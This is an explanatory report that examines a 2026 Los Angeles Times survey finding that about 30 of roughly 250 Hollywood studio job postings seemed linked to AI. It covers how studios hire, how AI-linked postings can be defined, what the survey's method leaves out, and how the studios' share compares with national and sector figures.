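# The Los Angeles Times survey of AI-linked job postings at Hollywood studios

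## Hollywood studios, how they hire, and what generative AI is

On 26 July 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hollywood's open secret* that about 30 of roughly 250 film-studio job postings still public in late June seemed connected to artificial intelligence (AI). The industry also sues AI companies and bargains with its unions over AI.

A job posting is a public advertisement for a position, and it may not lead to a hire. Some of the AI-linked postings the newspaper counted are for jobs building AI, others are for jobs using or managing it, and a few are for jobs protecting a studio's films from it.

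### The seven studios

The Los Angeles Times built a program to collect job postings at Disney, Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros., Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM. A studio here is a company that pays for films, oversees their production and sells them to cinemas, broadcasters and streaming audiences. These seven were also the only members of the Motion Picture Association, the industry's trade association, in the summer of 2026, according to its *Supporting Creators From Script to Screen*.

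Five of them are old Hollywood studios or successors to one. Universal helped start the trade association in March 1922. A photograph of the first meeting shows Carl Laemmle and Robert Cochrane of Universal with Adolph Zukor of Famous Players, the firm that grew into Paramount. Disney and Warner Bros. both date from 1923. Sony, a Japanese electronics company, entered the business in 1989 by buying Columbia Pictures, which also dates from the 1920s.

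Two of the studios in the survey have since merged. Paramount completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, the parent of Warner Bros., on 6 October 2026, and the combined company took the name Skydance, according to Skydance's *Paramount Completes Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery*. The price was $81 billion, and the deal came a year after Skydance had bought Paramount itself, according to ABC News' *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant* (2026). The two studios were still separate companies in late June, so the newspaper's survey covered seven employers. The same studios now have six owners.

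Universal's ownership may also change. The studio belongs to NBCUniversal, which belongs to the cable and broadband company Comcast. Comcast (2026) announced at the end of June that it would make NBCUniversal an independent company in about a year. The plan was still on track for 2027 when the third-quarter results came out in October, according to TheWrap's *Peacock Delivers 2nd Consecutive Quarterly Profit of $261 Million in Q3*.

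The other two employers came to film from technology. Netflix began as a DVD-by-mail service, according to its proxy statement (Netflix, 2026), and joined the trade association in 2019. Amazon, the online retailer and computing company, joined in 2024. Amazon MGM combines Amazon's own studio with an older one, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, which Amazon bought for $8.5 billion in March 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Closes MGM Deal After Regulators Decline to Oppose It* (2022). The purchase included a catalogue of more than 4,000 films, by Amazon's count.

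Netflix employed engineers long before it made a film, so a posting for a software engineer is less of a departure there than at Universal.

### How people get work in film

Studios fill permanent jobs much as other large companies do. They advertise on a careers site, and the people they hire join the payroll and stay on from one film to the next. Most of their lawyers, accountants, marketers, software engineers and researchers are hired this way, as are many of the executives who help choose which films to make.

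Netflix's staff numbers give some idea of the size of this group. The company had about 16,000 full-time staff at the end of 2025, about 10,900 of them in the United States and Canada, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US securities law requires. These figures cover the whole company, not only its film business. Netflix says it also employs people on productions, some of them part-time or temporary, who may work under union contracts. Their number varies through the year, and the report doesn't give it.

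Those uncounted people are the ones most outsiders think of as Hollywood. Once a studio agrees to a film's budget, it usually sets up a separate company for that film, and the producers hire people for the months the work will take. To cast actors, a casting director sends descriptions of the parts to agents, who put their clients forward, and the director chooses from the auditions. Writers also mostly rely on agents to sell their scripts or get them work rewriting someone else's. For the crew, the producers hire a small number of department heads, such as the cinematographer, the costume designer and the editor. The department heads then hire their own assistants, often by phoning people they worked with on their last film.

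Union agreements set the terms for most of this work, including minimum pay, hours, and contributions to health and pension funds. SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors and broadcast performers, the Writers Guild of America represents screenwriters, and other unions represent directors and crew. The employers bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP).

A count of studio postings will therefore include staff jobs and almost no project work, though effects and animation companies advertise some fixed-term jobs for a single production.

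About 400 people might work on a film about a lighthouse keeper that ends with a storm too dangerous to shoot at sea. The screenwriter, director, actors, camera crew, carpenters and editor are hired for that film and leave when it ends, so none of them would appear in a survey of studio job postings. The survey might pick up the jobs of the executive who bought the script, the lawyer who drew up the contracts, the analyst who works out which audiences should see the trailer, and the engineer who maintains the software for simulating water. But it would count those jobs only if they were vacant at the time, so a studio with fifty AI engineers and no vacancies would add nothing to the total.

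The storm requires visual effects, which are images that artists create or alter after live filming or separately from it. If Disney makes the film, the work may go to its own effects company, Industrial Light & Magic, whose vacancies can appear among Disney's postings. The Los Angeles Times found postings from that company and from Disney's sound unit, Skywalker Sound. If a studio pays an outside firm to create the storm, that firm does its own hiring, so the studio has no such vacancy to advertise.

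Suppose the editor uses an AI tool to remove a stray microphone from a shot, and the screenwriter tries a chatbot on a weak second act. Neither use appears in the job postings. If the studio also advertises for an engineer to train software on footage of waves, that counts as one AI-linked posting, whether or not the software is ever used in the film.

### Machine learning and generative AI

Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Such rules work poorly for one tedious job in visual effects, which is tracing an actor's outline in every frame to put a new background behind them. A film runs at 24 frames a second. A programmer could write rules for finding the outline based on edges and colours, but they would fail when wind blew the actor's hair.

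With machine learning, the programmer starts instead with thousands of frames that artists have already traced by hand. The software predicts the outline in one frame and measures how far its prediction is from the artist's line. It then adjusts its internal numbers, which may run into the millions, to bring the next prediction a little closer. After many rounds, it can trace actors who appear in none of the original frames. Engineers call the process of adjusting the numbers "training" and the finished set of numbers a "model".

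Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images, video or sound. It is trained in a similar way to other machine learning, but for a different task. A large language model learns mainly from text, by predicting the next word in a passage. Once it predicts well enough, it can write passages of its own. It can also sort and summarise text, so a studio might use one to label scripts rather than to write them.

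Engineers train many image generators by adding random speckle to pictures and having the model remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with only speckle and removes it step by step, guided by a typed description. Video generators must also keep the picture consistent from one frame to the next, which is harder.

Effects companies took up machine learning well before generating pictures or video from text was practical. For *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), Digital Domain trained software on detailed scans of the actor Josh Brolin's face so that it could turn rough footage from a camera on his helmet into fine facial movement for the villain Thanos. Tools that turn a typed sentence into a convincing picture reached the wider public only in 2022, and usable video came later.

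The two categories are not always easy to separate in practice. In *Writers strike*, a report for the Associated Press, Dalton (2023) listed some of the ways film and television already used AI. Netflix's recommendations are clearly not generative, since they use machine learning to pick existing titles for each viewer. The opening sequence of the Disney+ series *Secret Invasion* is clearly generative. Dalton's other examples, a younger Harrison Ford in the 2023 Indiana Jones film and a younger Mark Hamill in *The Mandalorian*, are harder to classify. De-ageing grew out of older effects work, but a model that puts a young face on an old actor also produces images that nobody filmed.

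AI in film can do more than generate video from written prompts. *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026) describes the start-up that the actor and director Ben Affleck sold to Netflix in March 2026. It built models for work done after filming, such as correcting inconsistent lighting and filling in missing shots, and did not offer prompt-based video generation. A job advertisement that mentions only "AI" could refer to this sort of work, to a video generator, or to software that traces outlines.

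### The 2023 strikes

Project workers, whom a count of job postings leaves out, were mostly the ones who made AI a strike issue in Hollywood. Screenwriters walked out in May 2023 and actors on 13 July, over pay, benefits and job protections as well as AI. Dalton reported at the time that well-known actors feared losing control of their likenesses, while unknown ones feared losing the work altogether. SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and reuse their likenesses forever without consent. The AMPTP called this a deliberate distortion and said its offer required a performer's consent for any digital replica, an AI-made copy of a real person's voice or likeness. Snow, looking back three years later, gives the union's account as fact. The writers were willing to use AI as a tool but did not want its output to count as "literary material",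 the contract term for scripts, because credit and pay depend on that classification. Few people expected software to displace many actors or writers during the three-year contracts, but both sides knew that concessions made in one contract are hard to reverse in the next. The next round of contracts came in 2026.

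## How the Los Angeles Times counted AI-linked job postings

The Los Angeles Times used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to build a scraper that collected roughly 250 job postings. About 30 of them "seemed to be connected to AI". The newspaper explained its method in three sentences of the article and appears not to have published a separate note on it.

### Collecting the postings

A scraper is a program that pulls chosen data from web pages and arranges it in a usable form such as a spreadsheet, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. To collect job postings, a scraper usually opens a company's careers site, follows the link to each posting, and copies the title, location, date and description into a row of a table. It then repeats this on the next page of results. A person could do the same by copying and pasting, but much more slowly. A journalist can describe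 the program to Claude Code in ordinary English, and the tool writes the code.

Collecting the postings was probably the most reliable part of the survey. According to CJR's *Scraper Factories* (2026), a data journalist who knows some code can usually write a scraper or two for one story without much difficulty. Collecting from seven employers is a small job compared with the work of Columbia University's Tow Center, which now uses AI to gather data from hundreds of websites at once.

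Deciding which postings belong in a survey of film studios is harder, because most of the seven are part of companies that do many other things. The Ankler, an entertainment industry publication, had this problem in early 2024 when it reviewed listings from several of the same companies, as summarised in LAist's *Industry Turmoil In Hollywood Steers The Job Market In New Direction*. NBCUniversal's careers site had a large "other" category, which ranged from a sous-chef at the Universal Studios theme park to a director of influencer engagement at the streaming service Peacock. Netflix had 85 openings in Los Angeles, nearly one in five of them in games, and Warner Bros. Discovery had 111.

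Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery alone had 196 openings around one city, but two years later the Los Angeles Times found only about 250 at all seven employers. Hiring may have slowed, but the low total also suggests that the newspaper counted only a fairly narrow set of each company's postings.

The result depends on which postings the newspaper included. If it had included another 100 theme-park and restaurant jobs with no connection to AI, the same 30 AI-linked postings would make up 8.6% of the total. If it had instead included 50 more Netflix engineering jobs, half of them in machine learning, the share would be about 18%. Disney labels each posting with the business it belongs to, such as "The Walt Disney Studios" or "Industrial Light & Magic", which would make its postings easier to sort. The newspaper hasn't said whether it used labels like these.

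### What the newspaper left out

The most serious omission is that the Los Angeles Times does not explain how it decided which postings were "connected" to AI. A reporter may have read all 250 postings and judged each one, a program may have searched them for certain words, or an AI model may have sorted them. The newspaper mentions Claude Code only as the tool that built the scraper.

The article also has no table of results by studio. Disney had "ten or so" AI jobs, and the jobs the article describes include at least three each at Netflix and Amazon. That makes about 16, and leaves roughly 14 postings with almost no information. Some of these were at Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony, but the article gives no count for any of the four and quotes none of their advertisements.

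The newspaper reports no check on the sorting, such as having a second person classify the same postings, and it did not publish the list of postings. Companies take advertisements down when they fill or drop a job, so nobody can now repeat the count from the careers sites.

There is no earlier count to compare with the Los Angeles Times's. The only sign of change in the postings is the newspaper's remark that one Netflix job, "Manager, Generative Workflows", did not exist a year before. During the 2023 strikes, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *As actors and writers push back on automation* (2023) described an "AI hiring boom" in Hollywood based on individual listings at Netflix, Disney, Sony, Amazon and CBS, including one for a Netflix product manager with a salary of $300,000 to $900,000. But it didn't give the total number of AI jobs or their share of all postings, and LAist's summaries of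 The Ankler's counts don't separate out AI jobs. The share of AI-linked postings may well have risen since 2023, but nobody seems to have measured the change.

### Three tests of "AI-linked"

Since the newspaper's rule is unknown, the practical thing is to try some plausible rules on real postings.

A keyword test counts a posting if a term such as "AI" or "machine learning" appears anywhere in the text. A skill test counts it only if applicants must already know how to build or use AI. A duties test counts it only if the work is mainly building, using or managing AI.

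A computer can apply the keyword test to 250 postings in seconds. The skill test takes more care, because employers often list some qualifications as required and others as desirable. The duties test requires a reader who understands the job. The best test depends on the purpose. Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), for example, use AI-related postings to measure employers' demand for workers skilled in AI, so a posting that mentions AI only in passing is of little use to them.

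Five Disney postings from 2026 show how far apart the tests can be:

| Posting | AI keyword | Required AI skill | Mainly AI duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-graphics supervisor, Vancouver | Yes | No | No |
| Computer-graphics supervisor, London | No | No | No |
| Senior content-security engineer, California | Yes | No | No |
| Director of content-security engineering, California | Yes | No | No |
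| FaceSwap supervisor, London | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Los Angeles Times reported that Industrial Light & Magic, Disney's effects company, wanted supervisors to "explore emerging technologies (including AI/Machine Learning)". The same phrase appears in Disney's *CG Supervisor* (2026), a 17 June advertisement for a job in Vancouver leading the technical side of computer graphics on a film, though this may not be the exact posting the newspaper counted. The phrase is part of one of the job's eleven duties. The others include forecasting how much storage a film will need, helping to price the work, and mentoring colleagues. Applicants need years of visual-effects experience and a good knowledge of the Linux operating system, but they don't need any experience with AI.

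The Vancouver job wasn't open, either. Disney states at the top of the advertisement that it is "not actively hiring" and is collecting résumés in case the role becomes available. Disney's advertisement for a senior VFX producer in Vancouver has the same notice. If the scraper picked up advertisements like these, some of the 250 postings, whether or not they were linked to AI, were for jobs that weren't open at the time.

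Two weeks earlier, Disney had advertised a job with the same title in London. The work in the London version of Disney's *CG Supervisor* (2026) is much the same: choosing the technical approach, forecasting storage, and supporting bids for new projects. The London supervisor must "stay current with industry advancements", but the advertisement doesn't mention AI or machine learning. Someone in the London job is presumably about as likely to come across machine-learning tools as someone in the Vancouver job. A keyword test would count only the Vancouver job, because of four words in brackets in its advertisement.

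Content security jobs, which mainly involve stopping unreleased films from leaking, are a different sort of hard case. The newspaper counted three at Disney. Disney advertised at least three in Glendale, California, in the first half of 2026, though they may not be the same three. Disney's *Sr Content Security Engineer* (2026) mentions AI once, at the end of the last of ten duties. The engineer would contribute to projects on privacy, copy protection, watermarking (hiding a mark in a film so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source) and "AI-based content usage reviews". AI is more prominent in Disney's *Director, Content Security Engineering* (2026), where planning for its adoption is one of five areas the director would run. An understanding of the security of AI systems is a desired qualification for that job, but not a required one.

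Calling these jobs AI-linked is reasonable if the term includes guarding against AI, as the Los Angeles Times evidently thought it should, but they are still mostly ordinary security jobs.

The Los Angeles Times gave effects supervisors and content-security jobs as examples of Disney's ten or so AI-linked postings, so it must have counted postings that mention AI only in passing. It used the plural "supervisors", so there were at least two of those, plus three jobs in content security. If all five resemble the advertisements above, about half of Disney's AI-linked postings would fail both the skill test and the duties test.

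The marketing jobs at the other studios are harder to judge without their wording. One example is the analyst who works out which audiences should see the trailer for the film about the lighthouse keeper. If the studio requires experience building machine-learning models and wants the analyst to build ones that predict ticket sales, the job passes all three tests. If the studio only calls itself "AI-first" in its opening paragraph, the job passes only the keyword test. If the studio asks for "predictive modelling in Python" without mentioning "AI" or "machine learning", a keyword search will miss the job even though it consists largely of machine learning.

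The clearest case in the table is Disney's *FaceSwap Supervisor* (2026). Industrial Light & Magic wanted someone to lead the use of machine learning to create digital faces, and asked for experience using or training neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Any sensible definition of an AI-linked job would include it, but Disney posted it on 9 July, too late for the newspaper's survey.

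### What employers mean when they mention AI

Passing mentions of AI are common well beyond Hollywood. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, examined US postings from July 2024 to June 2025 that contained any of 591 AI-related keywords. The researchers collected the words around each mention in a sample of several hundred thousand postings. They used software to group passages with similar wording into 27 themes, merged the themes into five categories, and put each posting in the category that fitted best.

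In 52% of the postings, the closest match was building AI or using it directly. Another 13.6% were about AI in recruitment, including postings where the employer told applicants it used AI to handle their applications. About a quarter had no clear theme. Many of these contained vague boasts or requests, such as a company calling itself "AI-first" or asking for "familiarity with AI". Most of the rest were about computer systems, customer-service chatbots and software that matches lorries to loads.

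The reasons job postings mention AI vary widely by occupation. In food preparation, 95% of AI mentions were about recruitment tools, so a restaurant posting that mentions AI is almost never for an AI job. In arts and entertainment, marketing and management, more than 60% of the postings that mentioned AI were about building or using it. A keyword search is therefore more reliable for film studio postings than for restaurant postings, though still not very reliable.

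If the newspaper had used keywords alone and 60% of its 30 postings involved building or using AI, that would leave 18, or about 7% of the 250. This comparison is rough, partly because the newspaper may already have excluded the least substantial mentions, which would make the proportion higher. Hiring Lab's main category is also looser than the duties test, because the software classified each mention by the words around it and not by how much of the job involved AI. The Vancouver supervisor, who would "explore" AI among ten other duties, could easily fall into that category.

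### How much a few errors matter

Thirty postings out of 250 is 12%. Both numbers are approximate, so the actual share might have been 11% (28 of 255, say) or 13% (32 of 245).

The newspaper's summary said that more than one in ten postings were likely connected to AI. That would no longer hold if five of the postings it counted were misjudged, because removing them would leave 25 of 250, which is exactly 10%. Disney alone had at least five doubtful postings, three in content security and two or more for effects supervisors, so applying a stricter definition only to Disney could bring the share down to 10% or less.

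Larger errors are possible because most studio postings have no connection to AI, so even a low rate of false positives among them can add many postings to the count. Suppose the true share was 5%, which is 12 or 13 postings, and the newspaper found all of them but also wrongly included 7% of the other 237 or so. That would add nearly 17 postings, for a total of about 29. This is almost the same as the published result, but more than half of the postings counted would be mistakes.

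This is more likely if a program sorted the postings than if reporters did. The newspaper quoted from several postings and described others in some detail, so its reporters clearly read a fair number. Reading all 250 at five minutes each would have taken about 21 hours, which is feasible for a newspaper investigation. If reporters read them all, 17 plain mistakes would be surprising, and a handful of borderline cases like the ones at Disney would be more likely. If a program did the sorting and reporters read only the postings they wanted to quote, an error rate of 7% would be less surprising.

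The newspaper's figure would be too low if its method missed AI-linked postings. If it missed one in five and included none by mistake, the true share would be 15%. The method seems most likely to miss advertisements for data analysts, since many describe machine learning without naming it.

The Los Angeles Times could have settled much of this by having two people separately classify all 250 postings using the same written rule, and reporting how often they disagreed.

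### Open postings and new postings

The survey covered postings that were public in late June, regardless of when the studios first published them. This gives extra weight to postings that stay up for a long time. A posting that stays online for 60 days is twice as likely to be there on any given day as one that stays online for 30.

Suppose AI-linked postings stayed up for 60 days and all others for 30. To keep 30 AI-linked postings and 220 others online, the studios would have to publish one AI-linked posting every two days and just over seven others a day. AI-linked postings would then be 12% of the open postings but only 6.4% of the new ones. If AI-linked postings instead came down after 15 days, the studios would be publishing two a day, and they would make up about 21% of new postings.

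Disney's advertisements don't show which case is closer to the truth. The FaceSwap job had a closing date of 17 July, eight days after Disney posted it, so a monthly survey could easily miss it. Advertisements for jobs that aren't open yet could stay up far longer because there is no vacancy to fill.

A researcher also can't simply rely on the date on each posting, because the same job can have different dates on different sites. Disney's main careers site has 1 April for the senior content-security engineer, while the French-language page for Disney's *Sr Content Security Engineer* (2026) has 7 April and the same job number. The dates for another security job are further apart. Disney's *Staff Content Security Engineer* (2026) is dated 27 February on the company's own site, 13 February on CareerBuilder, and 9 June on Career.com, where the posting closed two days later. Anyone who relied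 on the Career.com page would have mistaken a February job for a new one.

The job number is more dependable than the date because it stayed the same when the date changed. If the newspaper ran its scraper every day for a few months and recorded when each number appeared and disappeared, it could calculate the share of new postings directly.

### How other outlets retold the finding

The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, reported that over 10% of "new Hollywood job postings in June" were for AI-related positions. The Los Angeles Times had counted open postings, some of which may have dated from the spring or earlier. On the assumptions above, the share of new postings could be from about 6% to 21%. The phrase "AI-related positions" also suggests jobs that mainly involve AI, but the effects supervisor and security engineer jobs don't.

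Semafor also broadened the finding, writing that more than 10% of "Hollywood job adverts" were AI-related. The survey covered only seven employers, so it left out jobs at independent film companies and outside effects firms, and on project crews and casts. The share could be higher or lower if those jobs were included.

Bahamonde (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* on the Spanish-language news site Infobae, stayed closer to the original, keeping both numbers and the late-June date and correctly describing the vacancies as open. But the Los Angeles Times had written that about 30 postings "seemed" connected to AI, while Bahamonde wrote that the newspaper had identified about 30 jobs linked to it. Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies* quoted the more cautious wording, "likely connected to AI", and pointed out the irony of using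 an AI tool to do the survey. In the top comment, a reader complained that "AI" in such reports can mean entirely different things, citing software that removes green-screen backgrounds as an example.

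## Whether one in ten is a high share

Twelve per cent is about twice the share of job postings that mention AI across the United States, and slightly below the share that list AI skills in the sector that includes film. Neither comparison is exact, because nobody outside the Los Angeles Times knows what rule the newspaper used to identify AI-linked postings, and both national figures cover many employers that are very different from film studios.

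### All US employers

The figure closest in date is from the job site Indeed, where 5.9% of US postings were AI-related at the end of June 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). At that rate, about 15 of 250 postings would be AI-related, half the number the newspaper found at the studios.

Indeed uses a keyword test whose terms include "data science", so a posting for an audience analyst could count without mentioning AI. The test also counts postings that use one of the terms only in passing.

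Passing mentions of AI can be roughly excluded from both figures. If 52% of the US postings that mentioned AI were mainly about building or using it, as Indeed Hiring Lab found for the year to June 2025, postings of that kind made up about 3.1% of all US postings. At the 60% rate for creative and management jobs, the studios' figure would be 18 of 250, or about 7%. That is still a little over twice the national share, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on counting passing mentions.

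The date matters because the national share is climbing quickly. It was 4.2% at the end of December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) put it at 4.9% for the end of February in its March edition and 5.4% for the end of April in its May edition. Comparing the June survey with the December figure would suggest that studios mentioned AI nearly three times as often as other employers.

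The other main source is Lightcast, a company that analyses online job postings. Its data appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. In 2025, 2.6% of US postings required AI skills. The share was 4.26% in California, where most of the studios have their headquarters. Out of 250 postings, six or seven would require AI skills at the national rate, and about 11 at the California rate.

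Lightcast counts a posting if it includes at least one skill from Lightcast's own list of AI skills, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*. The most common group of skills on the list is "artificial intelligence", which appeared in 1.7% of all US postings in 2025, while generative AI skills appeared in only 0.4%. A posting with a fairly vague request for AI knowledge could therefore count, so the method may not be much stricter than a keyword search.

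The two sources rank countries differently by their share of AI postings. Lightcast's 2025 share was lower in the United Kingdom (1.9%) than in the United States, while Indeed's share for the end of June 2026 was much higher in the United Kingdom, at 9.4% (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). The different dates may explain some of this, but a country's rank evidently depends a good deal on who counts the postings and how.

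By either measure, the studios' share is high for a US employer. But "all US employers" includes trucking firms, hospitals and restaurants, and an employer's share depends heavily on the kinds of jobs it advertises. In December 2025, 45% of US postings in data and analytics mentioned AI, compared with at least 20% in software development, 14.9% in marketing, 8.8% in human resources and about 6% in accounting.

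Suppose a company in any industry advertises 100 jobs: 5 in data and analytics, 10 in software, 25 in marketing, 20 in human resources and 40 in accounting. If each type of posting mentioned AI as often as it did nationally in December, about 12 of the 100 would mention it. A real studio also advertises for lawyers and effects supervisors, and nobody has published the mix of jobs among the newspaper's 250 postings. But an employer can reach 12% by advertising for ordinary office staff and a few programmers, without any unusual interest in AI.

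Education has a similar effect. Postings that ask for at least a bachelor's degree are more likely to require an AI skill, according to the Atlanta Fed's *By Degree(s)* (2025), and many permanent studio jobs ask for a degree.

The large size of the seven studios matters less than it might seem, because the 5.9% figure is a share of postings, not of firms, and so already includes large employers' many postings. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Global Labor Market and Workforce Trends* (2026) reports that only about 5% of US firms have any AI-related posting and that the largest firms are the most likely to have one. Much of that difference arises simply because large firms post more jobs. If every posting had a 5.9% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with three postings would have about a 17% chance of at least one mention, and a firm with 250 would be almost certain to have one.

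### The Information sector

US statisticians put film and sound recording in the Information sector, along with software, publishing, broadcasting and data services. In 2025, 13.2% of the sector's job postings required AI skills, up from 7.8% in 2024. This was the highest share among the 15 sectors in Stanford HAI's chart and about twice the 6.5% in professional, scientific and technical services, which ranked second.

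The studios' 12% is ordinary compared with the sector's 13.2%. It may be low on a like-for-like basis, because Lightcast counts listed skills, while the newspaper's 30 postings include some that mention AI only in passing. The stricter estimate of 7% is about half the sector's share.

The difference in dates also makes the studios' share look higher relative to the sector's, because the survey took place in June 2026 and the sector's figure covers all of 2025. If the sector's share rose by as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, it would reach about 18.6%.

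But the sector is a poor stand-in for film, because software and data companies pull its average up. Suppose they publish 60% of the sector's postings. The sector would reach the published 13.2% if 20% of their postings required AI skills and only 3% of those from film companies, publishers and broadcasters did. It would also reach 13.2% if the shares were 14% and 12%. A studio with a share of 12% would be far ahead of its peers in the first case and exactly average in the second.

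A figure for film alone would settle whether one in ten is high, but nobody seems to publish one. Stanford HAI's chart has no row for arts and entertainment, though one wouldn't help much, because the US classification puts film studios under Information. Its arts and entertainment sector covers theatres, museums, sports teams and amusement parks.

A closer comparison comes from the UK, where 16.3% of postings in Indeed's arts and entertainment category and 22.4% in media and communications mentioned AI at the end of June 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges* (2026). These categories group jobs by type of work, not by employer, so neither would include a studio's accountant.

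The British figures can't be applied directly to American studios, since AI mentions are more common in UK postings generally. The arts and entertainment share was about 1.7 times the UK average. If the same ratio held in the United States, roughly 10% of arts and entertainment postings there would mention AI. The equivalent figure for media and communications is about 14%. These are guesses based on one country's ratios, but the studios' 12% falls between them.

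A comparison limited to American jobs may not suit the survey. Disney advertises film jobs in London and Vancouver, and the Los Angeles Times didn't say whether its 250 postings included jobs abroad.

### A 95% interval for 30 out of 250

Thirty out of 250 is a small count, so a few more or fewer vacancies would have changed the share. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true share in about 95% of repeated random samples.

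The Wilson method is a standard way to calculate one for a share. It keeps every possible true share *p* for which the observed 12% is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

|0.12 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/250)

The standard error is the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the true share, *p*. Solving for *p* gives a range from 8.5% to 16.6%.

Indeed's national share is well outside this range. If the true share were 5.9%, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, and 12% would be more than four standard errors away. Fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 250 postings would contain 30 or more linked to AI. If the true share were 13.2%, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and 12% would be only 0.6 standard errors away, a difference that chance could easily produce.

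| Comparison | Share | Expected in 250 postings | Within 8.5–16.6%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI skills, all US, 2025 | 2.6% | 6 | No |
| AI skills, California, 2025 | 4.3% | 11 | No |
| AI terms, all US, June 2026 | 5.9% | 15 | No |
| AI terms, all UK, June 2026 | 9.4% | 24 | Yes |
| AI skills, US Information sector, 2025 | 13.2% | 33 | Yes |
| AI terms, UK arts and entertainment, June 2026 | 16.3% | 41 | Yes |
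| AI terms, UK media and communications, June 2026 | 22.4% | 56 | No |

The interval is only a guide, because the newspaper didn't draw its postings at random from a larger pool. It tried to collect every film-studio posting that was public in late June. If it succeeded and classified them all correctly, 12% was the share at that time, with no sampling error. The interval is useful only if late June is taken to represent other weeks of the year, when the studios would have had different vacancies.

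Even then, the method assumes that each posting is independent, but studios often hire several people for one project. The survey found two senior jobs at InterPositive, the start-up Netflix bought from Ben Affleck, and three in content security at Disney. One manager's decision could have added two or three postings to the count. If, because of this clustering, the 250 postings carried only as much information as 125 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 7.4% and 18.9%. It would still exclude Indeed's 5.9% and include the Information sector's 13.2%.

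Disagreement over which postings to count matters more. If a stricter definition left 18 AI-linked postings instead of 30, the interval would run from 4.6% to 11.1%. The studios would then be clearly below the Information sector instead of matching it, but still above Lightcast's national figure and slightly above its figure for California.

### The AI hiring reports of 2023

An increase since the 2023 strikes would be more newsworthy than a high share in one month. Semafor took the survey as a sign that the film industry was "increasingly incorporating" AI, although the survey covers only one date.

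Reports from the summer of 2023 are the obvious comparison. The Intercept was the first to report the $900,000 Netflix job on the company's machine-learning platform, and The Hollywood Reporter found the openings at Amazon Prime Video and CBS. The Los Angeles Times then gathered these and other listings into the "AI hiring boom" story that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reprinted. Disney's television business was looking for a senior vice president to keep up with technologies such as AI, and Sony was hiring for work on AI ethics.

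The Los Angeles Times acknowledged that several of these were ordinary technology jobs, such as software engineering, and that many didn't appear to involve developing films or shows. Netflix had long used machine learning to recommend titles, so a manager paid $900,000 a year to run its machine-learning platform could have worked entirely on software that viewers never notice.

The best evidence of a change came from Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator. He thought the pay indicated high-level strategic positions, and said the union hadn't previously seen a broader AI strategy or a focus on generative AI. He expected the studios to use the new staff to prepare for after the strike. Crabtree-Ireland knew the employers well, but he was leading a strike against them in which AI was a central issue, and he was responding to only a few advertisements.

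The only similar figure from 2023 is The Guardian's count of at least a dozen machine-learning roles at Disney. In 2026 the Los Angeles Times survey found "ten or so" AI jobs there. From these counts alone, Disney's AI hiring appears to have fallen slightly.

The figures don't support that conclusion or the opposite one. The 2026 figure covers Disney's film businesses, but Disney also owns television channels, streaming services and theme parks, all of which can use machine learning, and nobody knows how many of The Guardian's dozen jobs were in film. The types of job also differ. The Guardian counted machine-learning roles, while about half of the 2026 jobs were in content security or effects supervision.

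The total number of Disney postings is also missing for both years. The totals used here are invented, but nothing published rules them out. A dozen AI roles in 2023 would be 1% of 1,200 openings, and ten in 2026 would be nearly 17% of 60 film openings. If there were 100 openings in 2023 and 200 in 2026, the share would have fallen from 12% to 5%.

The reporters in 2023 were also looking for AI jobs, and nobody would have written a story about other openings, such as accounting jobs at Disney. A search for examples can establish that AI jobs exist, but not how common they are.

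The 2023 stories of a Hollywood "boom" also appeared just as AI hiring nationally was starting to pick up after a slump. Indeed Hiring Lab's AI share had peaked in early 2022, then declined, and began to recover only around the middle of 2023. The studios may have been early, but it is at least as likely that the strikes made reporters notice listings they would have ignored a year before.

### What a repeated count would need

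A repeated count would need to include all postings as well as AI-linked ones, because the AI share can rise even when AI hiring doesn't. Suppose the seven studios had 30 AI-linked postings among 500 in 2023 and 30 among 250 in 2026. The share would have doubled from 6% to 12% with no increase in AI vacancies. Such a fall in total postings is plausible, since LAist described continuing cuts and slower development in the industry after the strikes. Something similar has happened in US technology jobs generally. At the end of 2025, postings that mentioned AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while all technology postings were 34% below theirs.

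It would also need a comparison with other employers over the same period. Demand for AI skills rose 55% in a year and 72% from 2022, according to Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026). If the studios' share had been 7% in 2022 and had also risen 72%, it would have reached 12%. That increase wouldn't mean that Hollywood was adopting AI faster than other employers.

Anyone comparing the two sets of postings would have to apply the same written rule to both. Using each year's own list of AI terms would tend to show an increase even if the jobs hadn't changed, because the list tends to grow. Lightcast updates its list of skills every year, and its counts for past years can change when it revises its data. The term "agentic AI", for systems that carry out tasks with some independence, barely appeared in postings before 2025. A 2023 rule would miss it. If a 2026 rule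 were applied only to the 2026 postings, part of the increase would come from new vocabulary.

Employers' wording can also lower the share. Some may regard AI skills as too ordinary to mention, and others may retrain existing staff instead of advertising, as Lightcast's *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* points out. Few employers now ask office workers whether they can use email. If AI tools become as routine in editing and effects, the number of AI-linked postings could fall while more people use the tools.

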